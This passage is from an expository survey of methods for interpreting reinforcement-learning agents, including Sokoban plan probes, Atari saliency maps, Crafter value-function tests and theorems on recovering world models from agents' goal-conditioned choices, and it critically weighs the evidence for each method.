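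The network's design also made the plans unusually easy to find. Each position in the memory corresponds to a square on the board, and the same kernels apply everywhere, so a rule found at one square holds for the others. The hidden units of a CartPole DQN are not laid out by position in this way. Even in the DRC, the encoder's channels were not directly readable, because the encoder has no nonlinear functions and its activations can be mixed in arbitrary ways, like the cart's position and velocity in the earlier example. The researchers had to multiply the encoder's weights by those of the next layer before the patterns became clear.

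Four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights have similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not peculiar to one training run. But all five networks have the same design and play the same small game, with fixed rules and obvious places for a plan to start and end.

### Foraging in a larger world

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in ForageWorld, a more open environment. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 arena, but it sees only a 9 × 11 area at a time. The layout changes every episode. The agent is model-free, and its 512-unit recurrent memory does not form a map of the arena.

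Trained agents first explored in widening loops and then returned to places where they had found food. Across 7,978 analysed choices, they favoured places they had visited recently and where they had seen more food animals, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. An agent without recurrent memory did much worse. These results suggest that the agents remembered useful facts about each arena.

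Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an agent's past and future positions from its current memory. For positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, the probes did better than a baseline based on the agent's average movement. The researchers present this as evidence of long-term memory and planning that emerge without a world model.

The evidence for planning is weaker than in Sokoban. These agents were also trained to report their position relative to where they started, and without that objective the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Reward alone therefore didn't produce the position information that the probes read, although a linear probe might have missed information stored in another form. Removing the objective had little effect on the agents' movement patterns, even though it hurt their performance in large arenas, so at least some of the behaviour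 that looks like planning doesn't depend on the representation the probes found.

Predicting an agent's future position also doesn't show that the agent has a plan. If an agent is walking steadily north, a probe could use its position and heading to predict that it will probably be further north in 20 steps, even if the agent never compares routes. The Sokoban studies addressed this problem by changing the stored plan and checking whether the agent followed the new one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such intervention, so it is unclear whether their agents use the decoded future positions to decide where to go.

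## Changing the observation and watching the value estimate

The Sokoban researchers tested plans by changing activations inside the network. Other methods change only what the agent observes and record how the network's output changes. With a CartPole agent, for example, one could reverse the pole's angular velocity, keep the other three variables the same and compare the two value estimates. If the pole is leaning right, the estimate should be lower when the pole is rotating right than when it is rotating left.

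### Saliency maps

Early work of this kind produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made them by blurring one small patch of the current image at a time:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

I is the image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. They chose blurring because covering the patch with a grey square would add edges that the network might respond to. The patch then gets one score for the policy and one for the value estimate:

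S_policy = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_value = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. A patch scores 2 whether blurring it lowers the value estimate from 5 to 3 or raises it from 5 to 7, so the map shows how much a region affects the estimate but not in which direction.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side. Greydanus and colleagues found that the far left of the wall suddenly became salient for the value estimate and remained salient for the next 70 frames. They inferred that the agent had switched to a tunnelling strategy.

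In Pong, their agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, little was salient except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But they blurred only the current frame. The agent's recurrent memory might already have contained the ball's path, in which case blurring the ball would have had little effect.

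They also tested the maps in a case where they knew the right answer. They added pixels to the image that revealed an expert's next move. Some agents were trained to copy the expert with these hints, and others with random pixels in their place. The two groups looked alike in play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. When 31 students judged which of two agents had the more robust strategy, the share who chose the agent trained without hints rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

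### Testing explanations drawn from the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers were using such maps. It found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support.

They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game itself in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games. ToyBox lets an experimenter move objects and then draws a normal image of the result, whereas the agent would never see a blurred patch in play.

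If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the network's response depended on where the tunnel was. The test compared saliency maps with each other and did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in some places.

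The other tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score remained about as salient as before. The agent's behaviour depended on the displayed score, but the saliency maps could not show how. The researchers also expected enemies to be more salient when they were closer to the player, but found almost no relationship between distance and salience, even when they moved the enemies themselves.

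Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them. For example, Blüml and colleagues describe Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle, although saliency maps also highlighted the ball.

### What followed

Saliency maps remained popular, and Saulières counts 32 works that use them to explain agents' actions. Some later studies have combined them with the kind of test that Atrey and colleagues recommended. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues added up the saliency of each object in Breakout for agents trained with four methods. The bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with PPO or A2C, another method that adjusts the policy directly. Changing the colour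 of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely but did not affect the PPO and A2C agents. Similarly sized changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The maps therefore showed which agents depended on the bricks' appearance, but not what those agents had learned about bricks.

Explanations of trained networks are still hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses this by rebuilding the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. Its memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator in 64 games. Researchers can apply explanation methods to the console and compare the results with its known workings. So far, Maier and colleagues have only shown that this is feasible, and a method that works on a console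 might still fail on an agent.

Another approach is to find a counterfactual state, a slightly altered observation in which the agent would choose a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) creates these images with a generative network, but the network can produce scenes that make no sense. For example, one image in the earlier *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) contains two submarines, and Saulières reproduces a scene from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the title character is missing.

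Editing named variables avoids malformed images. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from a real state, changes one variable at a time and searches outwards until the agent's action changes. Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a DQN agent in a game where a taxi collects and delivers passengers. When the trained agent was about to pick up a passenger, its action stayed the same in only three states, which differed only in the destination, and moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. When it was driving south towards a passenger, its action stayed the same across 125 states. The agent had therefore learned that picking up a passenger requires an exact position.

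### Editing single facts in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) used similar edits to study value estimates. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It can earn 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a sword, each worth 1 point the first time in an episode. It also gains or loses 0.1 points whenever its health rises or falls by one unit. Health depends on food, water, energy and avoiding attacks.

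The agent is model-free and has no memory. It observes the nearby part of the map, its inventory and its own condition as a list of symbols, so an experimenter can change one fact exactly. Naderi and colleagues trained it with PPO, froze it after 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose recorded states that have some property, such as a diamond in front of the agent.
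2. Make several versions of each state that differ only in the facts of interest.
3. Use knowledge of the game to decide how the values of these versions should rank.
4. Run the frozen value network on every version.
5. Count the state as a success only if the estimates meet the expected ranking.

The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of states.

The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the first diamond was collected in each successful episode, and made versions with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. To remove the diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone. They left out 21 states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe at once. The version with both diamond and pickaxe should have the highest value. These invented estimates would count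 as a success:

| | Iron pickaxe | No iron pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Stone instead | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the estimate for the diamond without the pickaxe were 1.3, the state would count as a failure. The real network succeeded in 3,330 of 3,483 states, or 95.61%. Random estimates would put the right version first 25% of the time.

The test for iron works the same way, except that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. For plants, the researchers compared a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for an achievement, with an unripe one. For the inventory, they took one observation from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories. In either observation, the value estimate should be lower with the later inventory than with the earlier one, because an agent with many tools has already earned most of the rewards.

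Naderi and colleagues measured the benefit of water as the value estimate with water in view minus the estimate with grass in its place. They calculated it with the agent's health set to 2 or 9 and its internal water level set to 0 or 9. The benefit should be positive, and largest when health and water level are both low. They did the same for food by removing cows.

| Test | States | Success rate | Rate for random estimates |
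|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Water | 9,473 | 82.25% | about 23% |
| Food | 9,692 | 83.24% | about 23% |

For water and food, if the four differences were random, the right benefit would be the largest one time in four, and the largest difference would be positive 15 times in 16.

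The network learned the effect of thirst on water's value more reliably than the added effect of poor health. In 98.47% of states, water raised the estimate for an agent at low health more when the agent was thirsty than when it had just drunk. For a thirsty agent, water raised the estimate more at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states.

### Why most episodes ended in lava

The agent walked into lava, which ends the episode at once, in 69.0% of the recorded episodes. The value estimates suggest a reason. They were high at the start of an episode and fell towards zero as the agent collected achievements, after which it had little to gain and could still lose points. With a discount of 0.99, losing a unit of health now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018. Walking into lava is worth more than that, 0, because it carries no penalty.

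Just before the agent entered lava, its value estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, and its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%, so it was often about to lose health. This fits the explanation, but more than a quarter of the estimates were not negative, and the figures do not show how often the agent avoided lava in similar states.

Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending episodes this way and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The original reward had therefore given the first agent too little reason to stay alive. The experiment does not establish that the first agent entered lava to avoid losing points, because a penalty would also teach a careless agent to avoid it. It also compares only one training run with the penalty and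 one without.

Naderi and colleagues interpret the falling estimates as evidence that the network had learned the environment contains a finite amount of reward. But a value function estimates what the agent will earn with its own policy, which may be much less than the reward available. The agent collected a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes, and 64.2% of the episodes without one still ended in lava. In those episodes, at least one more point was available in principle. The low estimates may show only that this agent seldom earned much more once its inventory was full.

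### Does the value function contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. Their results are good evidence that the network's estimates reflect several rules about which situations lead to reward. But a world model also predicts how the environment changes, and the tests do not measure whether the network can do this. During training, the agent often faced a diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory and received a point a moment later. The network could learn to value this combination highly without representing that the diamond will move from the map to the inventory. All the diamond states came from just before a successful collection, so the test does not show whether the network can infer that a distant diamond is reachable.

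The expected ranking can hold even if the network has not learned that the diamond depends on the pickaxe. Suppose its estimate starts at 0.1 and always rises by 0.6 for a diamond and 0.5 for a pickaxe. The version with both gets 1.2, the highest of the four, although the diamond adds just as much when the agent cannot collect it. A stricter test would check whether the diamond raises the estimate more with the pickaxe than without it, as the water test does for thirst. A fixed bonus for the pickaxe is unlikely here, because adding tools usually lowered the estimates, but the reported success rate doesn't rule it out.

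As with the value-equivalent models described earlier, even perfect value estimates may fit more than one set of dynamics. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze with one goal, where a square d steps from the goal has a value of γᵈ. With a discount γ of 0.99, every square five steps from the goal has a value of about 0.95, so the values do not determine which of these squares a move leads to. Their method for recovering world models from agents trained on several goals uses a separate estimate for each action, while the Crafter network gives only one number for each state.

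The success rates also depend on which rankings the experimenters choose. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, so by the reasoning of the diamond test, stone with a wood pickaxe should be worth more than stone without one. Naderi and colleagues report that the network usually assigns a lower value to stone with the pickaxe. They attribute this to the inventory effect and to how common stone is, and treat it as a limitation of the method. But the lower value may well be correct, since an agent without a wood pickaxe can still earn a point by making one. A failed ranking can mean that the expert was wrong, and a set of successful rankings is not a random sample of what the network has learned.

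Finally, some edited states may never occur in play, and a network's output can be arbitrary on inputs unlike its training data. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the unedited state is always the one that should get the highest estimate, so some of the edited states might get lower estimates partly because they are unusual. Even a small edit can also change more than one relevant fact. Agents in Crafter don't lose their pickaxes, so a missing pickaxe normally means that the agent has yet to earn the point for making it. Stone is not a neutral replacement for a diamond either, as Naderi and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent can mine it.

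Elashkin and Grumberg also note that their edited states may be unreachable, but they see some value in such states because they can reveal how a policy responds to situations that ordinary play does not cover. Their method is also useful for studying behaviour because it records the agent's actions. The Crafter rankings cover only value estimates, which play no part in choosing actions. Presenting the edited Crafter states to the policy would show whether the agent still tries to collect a diamond when its pickaxe is gone.

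## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

The Crafter study compared an agent's value estimates with rules the experimenters already knew. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead derive the rules from the agent's choices. They prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, meaning that anyone could calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone, without seeing its weights or activations. The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and note which one it pursues.

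### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent must observe the full state and be able to reach any state from any other. CartPole doesn't meet these conditions, since its positions and angles vary continuously and an episode cannot continue after the pole has fallen. Sokoban doesn't meet them either, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again.

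The agent must also accept goals as part of its input, and always choose the same action for the same goal and history. The simplest goals are to take a certain action now, to be in a certain state at the next step, or to reach a certain state eventually. An investigator can combine these into sequences, and can give the agent several sequences at once, in which case it succeeds by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

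Finally, the agent's failure rate δ must be below 1 for every goal up to some depth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves each goal with at least 80% of the best possible probability, so if the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Meeting this bound for every goal is a much broader requirement than doing well on a single reward. The theorem is therefore compatible with value equivalence, where a narrower task lets an agent plan well with a wrong model.

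### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability p, and that the door then closes again. To estimate p, the investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Take action a first, then press the button 10 times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Take action b first, then press the button 10 times, with the door opening more than k times.

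The first action commits the agent to one side of this bet, so the investigator only needs to observe that action. Because the agent can always get back to the button and has no time limit, its best possible chance of success once it has chosen a side depends only on p. If p is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first action |
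|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | b |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | b |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | b |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | a |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | a |

The investigator cannot see these percentages, but can raise k one step at a time until an optimal agent switches from b to a, which happens at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. The published algorithm first subtracts one half from the switching point, which gives 0.25 here, but this makes little difference when there are many attempts. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

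An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may choose the worse side of a bet only if that side is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table, the worse side is never close enough, so this agent must also switch at 3. With more attempts, some bets become closer. If p is 0.5 and the agent presses the button 100 times, the two sides have chances of 46% and 54% at k = 49, and 54% and 46% at k = 50. The agent may choose either side of each bet, so it could switch at 49, 50 or 51. The estimate would still be between 0.49 and 0.51.

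### How accurate the recovered model is

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the button and pressing it and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so N attempts require a goal depth of n = 2N + 1. If p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses the agent's choices on either side of the switching point k*. These imply that "at most k* openings" and "at least k* openings" each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or 0.44 for a failure rate of 0.2. Because neither event is very unlikely, a version of Chebyshev's inequality implies that k* lies within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the expected number of openings, Np. Dividing by N gives the bound.

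For a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible errors are:

| True probability | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 501 (250 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

At depth 51, the bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions at that depth and still treat the transition as impossible. This limits the use of the recovered model for checking safety, since the dangerous transitions may be the rare ones.

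The bound is often pessimistic. In the example with 100 attempts, it allows an error of 0.056, but the actual error could not exceed 0.01. The bound shrinks as depth increases, whatever the failure rate, but an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs goals about eight times as deep as one with a failure rate of 0.2 to reach the same accuracy.

Real agents may not stay competent at such depths. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is not optimal and looks only at its current state and goal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time. For agents with small failure rates, their bound is much tighter, at 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31 for a depth of 100. However, their procedure needs the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether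 to certify the agent, so it can show where an agent's knowledge is reliable only for facts the investigator already knows.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to goals of depth 1, which have the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Richens and colleagues prove that no other method can recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices on these goals alone, even if the agent is optimal for all of them. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If action a opens the door with a probability of 0.9 and action b with 0.6, it chooses a. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so the choice does not reveal their values.

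In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition. An observer can still infer from these choices that one action is at least as likely to succeed as another, but can't recover the probabilities. The agent doesn't need a detailed world model, though it may have one.

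Agents trained on a single reward fall between these cases, because they may plan far ahead but pursue only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. That environment's transition function consists of 100 probability distributions, one for each state-action pair, so 46 bits can describe it only very roughly.

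### Tests on agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what they observed, and used it to choose actions for any goal. The extraction algorithm had access only to those choices.

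The experiments used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the door from the earlier example, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The chance of one success is 30%, of two in a row 9%, and of three in a row 2.7%, so the agent switches from betting on successes to betting on failures when the run of successes reaches three. Taking the midpoint between two and three and solving p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10 gives an estimate of 0.28 for p, the chance of success.

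Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. The table shows their mean errors, averaged over ten agents for each amount of experience.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
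| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. The bound in the theorem shrinks at the same rate.

For a given agent, however, the error hardly changed beyond a depth of about 50, probably because the agents' own models were imperfect. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 pairs of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error that remained. The algorithm therefore seems to have recovered the agents' models nearly perfectly, including their mistakes.

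These agents had explicit world models by design. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but not that one could extract a model from the policy of a model-free agent trained on many goals.

### Random policies and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. If its choices are partly random, the investigator looks for the point where it switches from favouring "more than k" to favouring "at most k".

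This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices contain no information about the door. The error bound is also looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For a failure rate of 0.2 and a true probability of 0.5, it is about 0.21 instead of 0.11 with 25 attempts, and 0.051 instead of 0.035 with 250. In an example with a true probability of 0.35 and 20 attempts, the switching point could be 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

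The second change lets the agent see only part of the state. The same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill at moving around. With no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button and press it as many times as necessary. Only the agent's first decision matters, when it judges which event is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if there were a penalty for slowness.

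The theorem requires an agent to be competent at judging odds. An agent with this skill could reveal accurate transition probabilities even if it navigates clumsily, while a skilled navigator without it might reveal very little. A high score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets the theorem's conditions.

The result for partial observation also depends on defining the goals by the true state. The agent may achieve such a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to observations and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

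Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead studies bets about future observations and assumes only a limit on the agent's average failure rate. Simple bets on whether an event will happen don't reveal its probability, because an optimal agent bets the same way whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that prefers betting on the event to entering any of the first seven lotteries, but not the other three, puts the event's probability at about 0.7. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average failure rate of 1%.

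Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a goal with 25 attempts combines more than 33 million possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that bets between two sequences, like those in the experiments, are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n. But the chance of 100 failures in a row at the door is about 3 in 10¹⁶, so no practical number of test runs could show whether an agent had chosen the better side of a bet involving such a long run.

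### The true dynamics and the agent's own model

The theorem concerns the true dynamics of the environment, but someone interpreting an agent may want to know what model the agent uses. Suppose an agent's internal model gives the door a 0.6 probability of opening, when the true probability is 0.3. Its choices will switch at 6 out of 10, and the algorithm will return 0.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent isn't competent. At k = 5, it bets that the door will open more than five times, which has a 5% chance of happening, when it could have taken the opposite bet with a 95% chance of winning.

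Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model if one assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. They describe this as an additional assumption of consistency. It differs from assuming competence, which implies that the output is close to the truth. If the agent is only consistent, the output describes its model, which may be wrong. One cannot tell from the output alone which assumption holds.

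Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An investigator who fits a model to an agent's choices without checking how well the agent performs may therefore get a model that justifies the choices but doesn't match the environment.

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that had memorised the right first action for every bet would give the same answers without predicting anything. The method can also miss knowledge the agent has. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, its choices may be misleading, and a probe might do better.

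The recovered probabilities also leave some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities do not always show which of two variables that change together affects the other. Nayebi adds that they generally cannot show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

### Which agents one could query

Most of the agents discussed so far have no input for goals. One cannot offer a bet to a CartPole DQN or the Sokoban agent, because each can only pursue the reward it was trained on. The agents that best fit the method are research agents that take instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language Richens and colleagues use for goals. Some can follow instructions they never saw in training. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting these agents' world models to debug their behaviour, but have not done so.

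Agents that follow instructions in ordinary language could also receive such bets. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose among high-level actions, such as picking up a block. The recovered model covers only actions that the agent can reliably carry out in a given state. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, a language model predicts the results of actions. Planning is more efficient when the search is limited to feasible actions. The experiments do not extract a model from an agent's choices, so the theorem remains untested in this setting.

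Nayebi suggests offering the most advanced AI agents choices between bets and lotteries in open-ended settings. Investigators would not have to list every state of the world, because each bet concerns a single event after a particular history. They would still need evidence that the agent bets well, which they can check only for events whose probabilities are known or that occur often enough to estimate their probabilities.

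The number of queries required is a further obstacle to recovering a complete model. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per goal, a binary search for each switching point takes about five queries, so the full model takes about 10,000. That is manageable, but four boxes and a player can occupy an 8 × 8 Sokoban board in up to 38 million ways. In environments of that size, an investigator would have to choose a few important transitions and query the agent only about those.

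## Models built so that their contents can be read

The methods described so far examine agents that were not designed to be read. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that waiting until after training to look for structure is too late if the aim is to learn how the environment works, because a network trained only to predict may never form the structure that people look for. It cites a study in which models predicted planetary orbits accurately, but probes found that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

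Posner and colleagues propose mechanistic world models, a design for future systems that would store knowledge as a set of reusable mechanisms. A mechanism m = (V, f) consists of entities V and the activity f through which they change. In CartPole, V might be the pole's angle and angular velocity, and f the effect of gravity on them. The same mechanism could also describe a pendulum with no cart. The Sokoban agent is a partial counterexample to the argument for this design. It learned readable rules from reward alone, although its grid-shaped memory made them easier to find.

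Much of the work on readable designs concerns the policy. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a policy in an interpretable form, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. These policies show how an agent acts but may contain little information about the environment. One example is the two-condition rule that balances the pole in CartPole. The designs below are meant to make the agent's representation of the environment readable as well.

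### Recovering the state up to a change of coordinates

A representation is identifiable if training can produce it in only one form, apart from a known ambiguity such as a rotation. Training a network only to predict does not guarantee this, because the network can mix the state variables and still predict perfectly. Klindt and colleagues prove that the learned representation is identifiable under some extra conditions.

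They assume that the state variables are independent, follow a standard normal distribution, and change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ is the correlation between a variable's successive values and η is fresh random noise. The encoder has one output per state variable. Training pulls the latent states of successive observations together, while a second term keeps the latent state normally distributed so that it cannot collapse. The best possible encoder then recovers the true state, up to a rotation or reflection.

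The proof works because nonlinear functions of the state are harder to predict than the state itself. If ρ is 0.9, successive values of a variable have a correlation of 0.9, but successive values of its square have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81. The earlier agent stores the position in one coordinate and the velocity plus the square of the position in another. The square has twice the variance of the velocity, so the second coordinate's correlation is (0.9 + 2 × 0.81)/3 = 0.84. With each coordinate scaled to a variance of 1, each coordinate's loss is 2 × (1 − correlation). The total is 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52, compared with 0.40 for an agent that stores position and velocity separately. Training therefore favours removing the square. It does not favour storing position and velocity separately over storing their sum and difference, because the sum and difference also have a correlation of 0.9.

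A linear probe can read every state variable exactly from such a representation, although a single coordinate may still mix several variables. In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. They also prove that the error stays small if training nearly reaches the optimum.

The guarantee depends on narrow assumptions. Within the class of environments that Klindt and colleagues consider, it holds only for the normal distribution. CartPole falls outside the theorem because its position depends on its velocity and the agent's actions affect both. Recovery was also much poorer on images from a robot arm pursuing goals, as described earlier. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend training on exploratory data that resemble a random walk, which a skilled agent does not normally produce.

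### Separating mixed variables

The remaining rotation can be a practical problem. *DSReg* gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent coordinate mixes the positions of both objects, a change meant for the cup also affects the knife.

DSReg separates the variables by looking for the rotation of the coordinates that gives the fewest dependencies between coordinates and parts of the observation. It estimates these dependencies from data. Suppose the cart's position affects 60 pixels and the pole's angle affects 20 of the same pixels, for a total of 80 dependencies. If each coordinate is instead a mixture of both variables, each affects all 60 pixels, for a total of 120. The paper proves that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the individual variables, apart from their order and signs, if no two variables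 affect exactly the same parts of the observation and no effects cancel out exactly.

On image encoders trained from scratch, DSReg separated the variables as well as a rotation fitted using their true values. When two variables affected exactly the same parts of the observation, it could separate the pair from the other variables but not from each other, as the theory predicts. The method needs no retraining, and a rotation loses no information. However, it relies on an encoder that already represents the state correctly up to a linear transformation, and all the tests used simulated or rendered scenes. Someone would still have to work out which coordinate represents the cup.

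### World2vec

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that the latent dynamics models of successful agents often predicted badly. In *world2vec* (October 2026), they and two colleagues describe a model they designed to avoid this problem.

The encoder turns three consecutive images into a latent state z. A second network outputs a velocity field f̂, which gives the rate at which the latent state changes under an action a. The model multiplies this rate by the time between frames, Δt, to predict the next latent state:

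ẑₜ₊₁ = ẑₜ + Δt f̂(ẑₜ, aₜ)

During training, the model repeats this step 10 to 40 times, and the loss averages the squared distances between the predicted latent states and the encoder's outputs for the real images. This penalises small errors that accumulate, which a one-step loss can miss. To prevent collapse, one version of world2vec adds SIGReg to the loss, as LeWM does, and a contrastive version adds a term that pushes the latent states of different observations apart. Neither version uses rewards. For each task, the model was trained on 200,000 images from random behaviour.

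The researchers checked for identifiability in practice by measuring consistency across training runs. They trained the same model several times from different random starting weights and encoded the same observations with each copy. They then fitted the best affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one copy's latent states to another's and reported the R² of the fit. If one copy stores position and velocity and another stores their sum and difference, consistency is 100%. If the second copy instead adds the square of the position to the velocity, no affine map fits exactly and the score drops.

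The table shows consistency and latent rollout consistency (LRC) averaged over three tasks, with LRC measured after one second of simulated time. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM | world2vec (SIGReg) | world2vec (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17 million | 5 million | 18 million | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| Consistency | 43.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
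| LRC | 52.3% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Reward, Pendulum | 668 | 911 | 5 | 434 | 826 |
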